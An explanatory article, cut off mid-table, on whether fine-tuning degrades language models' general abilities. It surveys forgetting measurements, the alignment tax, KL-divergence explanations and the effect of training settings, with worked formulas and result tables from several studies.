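# Does fine-tuning degrade a language model's general abilities, and can BLEU and BERTScore detect it?

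## What does it mean for fine-tuning to degrade a model's general abilities?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Companies and researchers use it to turn a general model into a better programmer, a safer assistant or a specialist in medicine or law. It can also unintentionally make the model worse at things it could do before. For example, a model fine-tuned on contracts may get worse at arithmetic. Researchers look for such losses by testing the model before and after fine-tuning. When the answers are whole passages of text, some researchers compare each one with a reference answer using an automatic score, such as BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, or BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context.

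### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During pretraining, developers adjust these weights so that the network predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Predicting this text well requires grammar, facts, several languages and some ability to calculate. The network learns all of these in the same set of weights, with no separate part for French that a developer could lock while training the model on law.

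A pretrained model has learned many facts but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through several stages of fine-tuning, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. The base model already had the fact, but the two models use it differently.

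The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given example answers token by token. Take a prompt $x$, say a contract with a request to summarise it, and a lawyer's summary made up of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$. At each position $t$ the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the lawyer's summary that comes before. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is large when the lawyer's actual tokens were improbable. In plainer symbols than those of Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, it is

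$$L = -\bigl[\log p(a_1 \mid x) + \log p(a_2 \mid x, a_1) + \dots + \log p(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\bigr],$$

where $p$ stands for the probabilities that the model computes with its current weights. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the sum falls, nudges them all, and goes on to the next examples. As Lambert points out, pretraining uses the same loss. The main differences in SFT are that the prompt's own tokens do not count towards it and that the steps are usually ten to a hundred times smaller.

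Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or a model has marked one as better. The best-known method, DPO, comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and trains on the pairs directly, with no reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss that Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give comes to

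$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log r_{\text{better}} - \log r_{\text{worse}}]\bigr).$$

Here $r_{\text{better}}$ is the probability of the better answer under the model being tuned, divided by its probability under the starting model, which is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. The ratio $r_{\text{worse}}$ is defined the same way for the worse answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the bracket is zero. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model being tuned close to the starting model.

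In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for using a reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Researchers call training on-policy when it uses answers the model has just produced, and off-policy when someone else wrote the text, as in SFT on a lawyer's summaries.

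LoRA concerns a different choice, namely which numbers training may change, and a developer can combine it with SFT or with DPO. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the network used to compute $W_0x$ from its input $x$, it now computes, as *BaLoRA* (2026) writes out in slightly different symbols,

$$y = W_0x + BAx,$$

with $A$ and $B$ two thin matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and as many columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an $A$ and a $B$ of rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported a reduction in trainable weights of up to 10,000 times. It is tempting to conclude that a model whose original weights stay frozen cannot forget anything. But the term $BAx$ enters the output for every input, whether or not it has to do with law, so the model's behaviour can change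 anywhere.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Here, a model's general abilities are whatever it could do before fine-tuning, outside the task it is being tuned for. Forgetting is a measured drop in those abilities after fine-tuning, and researchers call it catastrophic when it is severe.

The word "catastrophic" was applied to forgetting in neural networks before language models existed. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, trained a network on one task after another. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned to answer all 17 sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. It then trained on the 17 sums that include a 2. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five passes over the second, to 1% after ten, and to zero after fifteen. People also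 forget old associations when they learn conflicting ones, but gradually. In a human experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then the same syllables with other adjectives, and they forgot the first list slowly.

French traces the collapse to the single set of shared weights, but the same sharing lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen. Learning the first sums means finding weights that get them right. Learning the second set changes those weights, and nothing in the procedure requires the new weights to work for the old sums. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model, with two million weights, on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task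 collapsed as it learned the next.

For small training steps, we can estimate when fine-tuning will harm an older ability. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the older ability. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old loss by roughly $-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}}\rangle$. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the product is near zero and the old ability changes little. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this approximation in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, but they describe such interference as one source of lost ability among several.

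The alignment tax is a form of forgetting in which a model loses general abilities because it was trained to be helpful or safe. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. Their first test used a long prompt of example conversations, without fine-tuning on human preferences. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code and large ones wrote better code. Ouyang and colleagues later observed the tax after reinforcement learning. Their tuned models scored below GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a common-sense test and French-to-English translation, even though people much preferred the tuned models' answers to their requests.

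### The score after, minus the score before

To measure forgetting one needs a retention suite, a set of tests outside the tuned task that the researcher runs before and after fine-tuning. The one that Joshi and colleagues assembled has nine categories: writing code, following instructions, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and refusal of harmful requests. Averaging over the suite gives one number for each model, and the basic comparison is

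$$\Delta = S(\text{tuned model}) - S(\text{starting model}).$$

A negative $\Delta$ means forgetting. Kim et al. and Sun et al. subtract in the opposite order, so forgetting is positive in their papers.

The result of this formula depends on the choice of starting model. Ouyang and colleagues compared their final models with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, whereas *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses a model that has already been through SFT as its baseline, which leaves out any loss caused by SFT itself. The formula also uses an average, in which new successes can cancel new failures. For this reason, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it.

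A hypothetical example shows why $\Delta$ must be measured separately. A law firm fine-tunes a general assistant twice on several thousand legal summaries, using different training settings each time. Its lawyers record the percentage of each model's summaries they would accept, and the firm also runs a small retention suite.

| Test (score out of 100) | Starting model | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
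| Legal summaries (the tuned task) | 52 | 71 | 71 |
| School mathematics | 80 | 79 | 62 |
| Python functions | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 70 | 66 |
| Following formatting instructions | 78 | 77 | 51 |
| Average of the four retention tests | 72 | 71.5 | 55 |
| $\Delta$ | | −0.5 | −17 |

The two runs are equally good by the first row, but Run B has ruined the model as a general assistant, while Run A has done almost no harm. The lawyers could not have noticed the damage, and the SFT loss would not show it, because every term in the loss concerns a token in a legal summary. A change to the weights that ruins the model's Python but leaves its summaries alone does not raise the loss, and the legal test contains no Python either. $\Delta$ could also have been positive, if practice at keeping summaries to length had made the model better at following instructions on other tasks.

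This happens in real training runs too. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on using software tools. In one run, the model lost much of its ability to answer science questions, yet the run would look successful if judged only by its final score of 64% on the tool test.

### Tests with a checkable answer, and tests without one

A program can check whether an answer is right on all four retention tests in the invented case. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the chosen option with the correct one, and for a sum, it compares two numbers. Even if a Python function runs to fifty lines that no one has written before, a program can execute it and check whether it returns the right values. The score on such tests is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers.

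Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked against a single right answer. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, 46% were for generating text and another 11% were for brainstorming. Classification and questions about a supplied text together made up about 6%. One of their example prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Two excellent stories might have hardly a sentence in common. Tasks like this, in which many differently worded answers are equally good, are called open-ended generation. A model could lose some of its skill at them while its multiple-choice scores stayed the same, so a retention suite made up only of checkable questions leaves much of ordinary use untested.

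A person or a program then has to grade the text. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to do this and relied mainly on their ratings. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade or compare answers. The third option is to store a reference answer for each prompt, written by a person or another model, and measure how closely the new answer resembles it. A single test suite may mix methods. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* uses accuracy for common-sense questions, BLEU for translation from French, and F1 for reading comprehension. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a short stored answer.

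BLEU and BERTScore are both overlap scores, which measure how closely an answer resembles its reference answer. They are attractive for open-ended tasks because they take little compute and need no human grader. They also give the same number every time for the same two texts and settings.

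## How much general ability do fine-tuned models lose?

Measured losses range from about one percentage point to more than thirty, and in a few experiments a single skill almost disappeared. The early evidence on large language models was mostly pessimistic. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of knowledge in models of one to seven billion weights after SFT. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, scores on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by about 10%, and the larger models forgot more than the smaller ones. That last result seemed worrying because developers were building ever larger models, but a larger model usually answers more questions correctly to begin with, so it has more to lose.

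Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies, most of which report heavy forgetting. Many of the studies trained a model on a series of research datasets, which is not how companies usually produce the models they release. Harmon and colleagues therefore tested released models. They also counted forgetting differently.

### Counting the answers that go from right to wrong

Harmon and colleagues compare the model's answers to each question before and after fine-tuning, so that they can count losses separately from gains. Let $F$ be the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and $G$ the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is then $\Delta = G - F$.

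Multiple-choice questions add a complication, because a model can pick the right option by luck before training and the wrong one afterwards without having forgotten anything. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. A guess is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$ and right with probability $1/k$, so there should be one lucky guess for every $k-1$ failed ones. All wrong answers are failed guesses under this assumption. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is therefore

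$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

Multiplying the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after training gives the part of $F$ to expect from guessing:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0).$$

A small experiment in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for the formula. The researchers wanted small models to plan industrial maintenance work with a fixed set of software tools, without having to read the tools' descriptions in every prompt. They trained LoRA adapters for Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 1,700 examples. Both models then planned better than an untuned Gemma that had the full descriptions in its prompt. The retention suite was 100 multiple-choice questions on general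 knowledge, school science and common sense. After fine-tuning, Gemma got 21 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and got 4 right that it had previously missed, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

With four options per question, the chance part is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.16}{3} \times 0.33 \approx 0.018,$$

and the corrected loss is $0.21 - 0.018 \approx 0.19$. The same correction applies to the gains, which shrink from 0.04 to about 0.02. To see how large the loss is, we can compare it with what Gemma knew at the start. By the formula, about 5 of its 84 right answers were lucky, which leaves 79 that it really knew. It lost 19 of those, or roughly a quarter.

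This correction is probably too small. The product assumes that, after training, the model is no more likely to miss a question it had guessed on before than any other question, but a model that had to guess once will probably have to guess again. If Gemma was still guessing on all five questions it had guessed correctly before training, it would miss three quarters of them, which makes the chance part 0.04 and the corrected loss 0.17. Under either correction, guessing explains little of Gemma's fall.

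The test has only 100 questions, and most results in this study come from single training runs. The untuned Gemma scored 84% with its weights in the usual 16-bit format and 87% in an 8-bit format, so a three-point difference can arise without fine-tuning. The 17-point fall is much too large to explain this way. If gains and losses had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 losses to 4 gains would occur only about once in a thousand trials.

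Qwen3 did worse. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 46% overall, and from 75% to 25% on the questions about logical fallacies, which is the score expected from blind guessing. Shemla and colleagues describe the overall result as 61% retention, since 46 is 61% of 75. This overstates how much Qwen3 retained, because a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25%. If we subtract the expected lucky guesses from both scores, the share of questions that Qwen3 knew falls from 67% to 28%, so it retained only about two fifths of what it knew.

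### Losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects. They compared each model with the version it was trained from. The table shows selected results as percentages of the questions, corrected for guessing. In the model names, "7B" means seven billion weights, and "Instruct" means the model had already been through general instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The last column gives the share of questions whose answers the starting model knew rather than guessed, which is the most it could have lost.

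| Starting model and further training | Lost | Gained | Most it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, general instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, further pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, SFT on a small set of reasoning examples (s1.1) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, SFT on a broad mix of reasoning examples (OpenThinker3) | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 |
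| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, SFT on reasoning about code (Nemotron Code Reasoning) | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on mathematics (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

Harmon and colleagues call most of these losses low to moderate, and in four of the seven rows the gains are larger. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would show the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B as slightly improved, although it now fails about one in seven of the questions it used to answer correctly. The balance of losses and gains also differs greatly between subjects. In mathematics, this model lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%. In the "culture" group, it lost 16.5% and gained 5.2%, while Llama 3.1 lost 25.3%. The culture group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence for a general loss of cultural knowledge.

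OpenMath2 is the exception. It lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge and gained almost nothing. Its results got worse even on the mathematics questions, with 17.1% lost and 6.9% gained, although its developers had trained it on mathematics. These questions are multiple-choice and cover subjects such as statistics and formal logic, and a model specialised in solving numerical problems may do badly with that format.

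Some answers changed for reasons unrelated to training, because Harmon and colleagues ran the models with some randomness in word choice, as is usual for chatbots. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time will be right on a first run and wrong on a second 21% of the time, even with no training in between, and the correction for guessing does not fully remove this effect. The noise seems to be small for large models. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% after a further round of reinforcement learning that seems to have changed it very little. Smaller models assign lower probabilities to their answers, so their answers probably change more often.

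These results also may not extend to a firm's first attempt at tuning a model on its own documents. Harmon and colleagues tested released models, and developers usually fix or withhold a new version if they find that it has become much worse on well-known benchmarks. A firm's first attempt has not been through this selection.

### Changes that a knowledge test does not show

A fine-tuned model may keep its knowledge but start to answer in the wrong language, refuse harmless requests or lose track of the user's request halfway through a conversation. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a retention suite to cover such changes. The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 test items, and sorts the results into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. Of its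 52 measures, 14 rely on an LLM judge. When the researchers repeated the judging with ten different judge models, the measured changes varied by only about one percentage point.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion weights, on legal and on medical data. All seven had already been trained as assistants, as is usual when a company adapts someone else's model. For SFT, they used 60,000 examples, half from law or medicine and half general. For DPO, they used 126,000 pairs of answers, 40% of them from the specialist field.

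The average change was −12.66% after SFT and −2.43% after DPO. To check that the data didn't cause the gap, Thede and colleagues ran DPO again under matched conditions and measured −2.71%. These are relative changes, not percentage points, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%, as does a fall from 10 to 9. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of Harmon and colleagues.

A fine-tuned model can improve on popular tests while losing other abilities. One of the legal models, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights, improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format or length. But it fell by 16.4% on the multilingual tests. The largest multilingual drop in the legal SFT runs was 29.4%, for the Llama models.

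The largest changes were in default behaviour. After SFT on the legal data, the measure of answer length and detail fell by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, but by only 3.4% for Qwen. Gemma and Llama also used lists, tables and similar formatting more than 40% less often, and their coverage of relevant points fell by 18.5% and 14.1% respectively. Gemma became much more likely to refuse requests that were missing some information, and its score for attempting such tasks fell by 54.9%.

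Some of these changes may not count as forgetting. Thede and colleagues include any systematic drift that harms the model's behaviour, but they concede that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. A lawyer, for example, may prefer the shorter answers. The average of −12.66% combines such changes with plain failures, such as wrong answers in mathematics, so it measures how far the models drifted and only partly how much worse they became. Overlap scores do not separate the two either. BLEU penalises an answer for being shorter than its reference answer, so a model that has become terse can lose points even if it has lost no ability.

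### Severe losses

The most dramatic figure in circulation comes from the software company Red Hat, which wrote in *OSFT explained* (2026) that a model's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 29% to 2% after fine-tuning on eight new tasks. The post credits this result to *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), a paper by Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, some of them at Red Hat, but the paper's April 2025 preprint does not contain it. The result probably comes from *TRACE* (2023), the benchmark that supplied the eight tasks. Its detailed results include a score of 2.12% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems.

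TRACE trains a model on eight tasks, one after another in a fixed order. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), each task has 5,000 training examples, and the tasks cover classification, text generation, code completion, reasoning and several languages. Four of the tasks, two of them numerical, accept only an answer that exactly matches the stored one, so training on them rewards a bare label or number. A model that learns to answer this way may stop writing out the intermediate steps that word problems require, which would help explain how training that includes arithmetic can severely damage a model's arithmetic ability.

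Nayak and colleagues also report a large loss, even though they used a method they had designed to prevent forgetting. The method confines changes to directions in the weights that matter little for what the model already knows. They used it to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat, an assistant from Meta, on the eight TRACE tasks in sequence, and tested six general abilities before and after.

| Test | Before | After |
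|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| BBH (a mix of hard reasoning tasks) | 40.2 | 34.2 |
| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 23.5 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 70.5 | 76.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Average | 47.2 | 46.6 |

The average falls by little more than half a point, but the model loses 70% of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Nayak and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces forgetting to "near-negligible levels", which is a fair description of the average but a poor one of the mathematics result in the second row.

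Heavy losses also occur without a long series of tasks. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models. They downloaded 16, eight for mathematics and eight for programming, and trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models' average score on a competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, but scores on the tests of general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

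This average gives equal weight to eleven rows of results, two of which come from the nutrition models, which did far worse than the rest. Tang and colleagues trained these models on 40,000 English meal descriptions for ten epochs. When someone described a meal in another language and the prompt asked for a reply in that language, the starting models used it 77.3% of the time and the tuned models 1.9%. Given a text unrelated to food, the starting models pointed this out in 98.8% of cases. The tuned models did so in 22.6%, and otherwise they invented nutritional values. Without these two rows, the average loss falls to 23.7 points.

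That loss is still large, but much of it is in following instructions. Seven of the eleven rows score whether the model followed an instruction, kept to a format or used the right language. One of the seven is named after MGSM, a well-known multilingual mathematics test, but Tang and colleagues score only whether the model introduces its result with the word for "answer" in the language of the question, not the mathematics. The average on that row falls from 90.6% to 50.2%. The other four rows test reading comprehension and planning, with losses of 11 to 34 points.

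### Why the measurements disagree

Tang and colleagues found large losses and Harmon and colleagues mostly small ones, although they tested some of the same models. One is s1.1-32B, which was fine-tuned on a small set of worked reasoning examples. On Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmarks, it lost 3.9% of the questions and gained 6.2%, a net gain. Tang and colleagues gave it mathematics problems with an extra instruction, such as to write only in lower-case letters, and counted the answers that were both correct and in the required form. It succeeded on 17.6% of these problems, compared with 31.9% for its starting model. LIMO, a model of the same size with similar training, lost 2.6% and gained 6.2% on the multiple-choice questions, but fell from 31.9% to 22.9% on the problems with an extra instruction. Since both groups tested the same fine-tuned models, the disagreement in these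 cases comes from the tests and not the training.

The two kinds of test overlap, because a multiple-choice test also requires a particular format. Harmon and colleagues asked for a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. In the output of the models trained on code, they found answers inside Python programs, and numbers where the prompt had asked for letters. A program that looks for the letter marks these as wrong. Some of the 17.7% that Nemotron Code Reasoning lost therefore comes from failing to follow the format, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model also lost knowledge.

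The choice of training data also has an effect. Harmon and colleagues gave the same tests to OpenThinker3 and the smaller Nemotron Code Reasoning model, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. OpenThinker3, trained on a broad mix of reasoning examples, lost 8.4%, while the Nemotron model, trained only on reasoning about code, lost about twice as much. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the narrower data caused the larger loss, but they found no single factor that explained all of their results with large training sets.

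The evidence on the training method is less consistent, particularly for reinforcement learning. Thede and colleagues found that SFT did several times as much damage as DPO, and their matched comparison makes this one of the better-supported findings. Tang and colleagues tested eleven models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, and their IFEval scores fell by only 0.2 points on average. But the starting models scored 43% on this test, against more than 70% for those in the SFT comparison, so their scores had less room to fall. Harmon and colleagues found so little difference between SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning that they reported the two together.

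Models forget more when they train on many tasks in succession, as one would expect if each new task can overwrite earlier ones. Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, an older, smaller Google model, on a series of classification tasks. Its average accuracy across all the tasks was 28.5% after a series of five and 7.4% after a series of fifteen. A model trained on all the tasks at once reached 80.0% on the five and 76.5% on the fifteen, so the longer list was only slightly harder to learn. These figures measure accuracy on the trained tasks, not general abilities, but the same weights store both. Most of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested had gone through only one further stage of training, often on a mix of several kinds of data, which is probably one reason they kept so much of their general ability.

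The loss also depends on the starting model, but a model's family doesn't reliably predict how large it will be. In the experiments of Thede and colleagues, Qwen was the most stable family in most respects, and Gemma and Llama drifted further on the same data. In the tool-planning experiment, however, Qwen3 lost 29 points and Gemma lost 17. Both models had LoRA additions of the same rank, but because the models differ in size and design, the additions came to 1.62% of Qwen3's weights and 0.63% of Gemma's. Shemla and colleagues say this difference likely contributed to the gap, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

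Studies disagree on whether larger models forget more. Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models, but Harmon and colleagues mostly found less. In the s1.1 series, the loss shrinks from 7.7% at 7B to 5.3% at 14B and 3.9% at 32B. Thede and colleagues, who tested models with up to 80 billion weights, found no consistent relation between size and forgetting.

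## What determines how much is lost?

Fine-tuned models that forget different amounts usually differ in several ways at once, including their training data, training method and starting model. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tried to separate these causes. The main candidates are whether the training text came from the model itself or from another source, the size of the training steps, and how much unused capacity the network had before fine-tuning.

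### Divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For a prompt $x$, let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the tuned model gives to it. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

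Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and that the starting model says yes with probability 0.8. If fine-tuning lowers this to 0.5, the divergence is

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 \approx 0.19.$$

If a question has two possible answers and fine-tuning lowers the probability of one from 0.8 to 0.01, the KL divergence is 3.19. If nothing changes, it is zero. The formula puts the starting model first, which gives most weight to the answers that were likely under that model. The result is therefore large when one of those answers becomes very unlikely under the tuned model. Putting the tuned model first would change the 3.19 to 1.54.

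Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this number predicts forgetting even when it is computed only on prompts from the new task, which is surprising because the calculation then involves none of the old abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with SFT in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six tests of general abilities. As the new task improved, the general scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics.

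Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs to find the reason than a language model allows, so they built a toy version. They taught a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any label of the right parity as correct, so 0, 2 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. The table shows how well a curve fitted to each candidate cause explains the differences in forgetting between runs. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the curve explains them fully.

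| What changed between starting and tuned network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities: KL divergence, starting network first | 0.96 |
| Output probabilities: KL divergence, tuned network first | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities: total variation (a simple sum of differences) | 0.80 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

The fit is looser in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. That is plausible, but there could be other causes, and their table comparing alternative predictors covers only the toy task.

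They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. It seemed to leave many weights unchanged, but only because the usual 16-bit number format rounded away tiny changes. In a 32-bit format, the models performed just as well, and no weights stayed unchanged.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

If a sum equals one half, a model might initially write "0.5" with probability 0.3, "1/2" with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, so it mostly trains on answers that are already likely. It makes the correct ones more probable, then samples again from the slightly changed model. In the ideal case, the wrong answers vanish and the correct ones keep their proportions, so "0.5" ends at 0.75 and "1/2" at 0.25.

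Now suppose that the same model goes through SFT on answers by a teacher who always writes "1/2". It ends with a probability of 1 on that form and has unlearned "0.5", although nothing was wrong with it. Both tuned models are always right. With the tuned model first, the divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ after reinforcement learning and $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ after SFT. (With the starting model first, it is infinite as soon as the tuned model rules out any answer completely.)

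Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always give a correct answer, the one that diverges least from the original model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent. They acknowledge that neural networks do not in general meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

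The example also shows that some divergence from the starting model is unavoidable. If the starting model is right with probability $a$, a model that is always right must have a KL divergence from it of at least $\log(1/a)$, which is 0.92 when $a$ is 0.4 and 4.6 when $a$ is 0.01. If forgetting grows with KL divergence, learning a task that the model can barely do should cause more forgetting than learning one it already gets right about half the time. Reinforcement learning also has trouble with tasks the model can barely do, since it rarely samples a correct answer to reward.

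Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning usually makes wrong answers less probable as well as making right ones more probable. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had credited this for the better retention in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. To separate the effect of pushing against wrong answers from that of training on the model's own answers, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used outside text, and one method in each pair included the push against wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers retained more and diverged less, with or without the push.

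The strongest evidence for the KL account is an experiment with "oracle" SFT in the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least by taking the starting network's own probabilities over the correct labels and rescaling them. SFT on labels drawn this way caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also ran SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both experiments kept the training method the same and changed only the target answers, which makes it less likely that divergence and forgetting are correlated merely because harsher training increases both. The KL account still lacks a mechanism, since Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger shift on the new task should disturb old knowledge.

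### Smaller steps

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the batch size sets how many examples each step averages over. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting by changing only these two settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with SFT on the same kind of tool-use data as Shenfeld and colleagues. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 64, the model scored 67.4% on the tool test, and its average on six general tests fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, its general average was 9.27 points higher, and its tool score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question out of 97. Most of the difference in general ability came from writing code and from following instructions, where the second run scored 69.9% and the first 40.1%.

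The contrast is even greater in a case from *Retaining by Doing* (2026), in which Chen, Razin and colleagues argued that on-policy data protects against forgetting. Joshi and colleagues repeated the case with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MMLU exam questions as the new task. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Training | New task | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|
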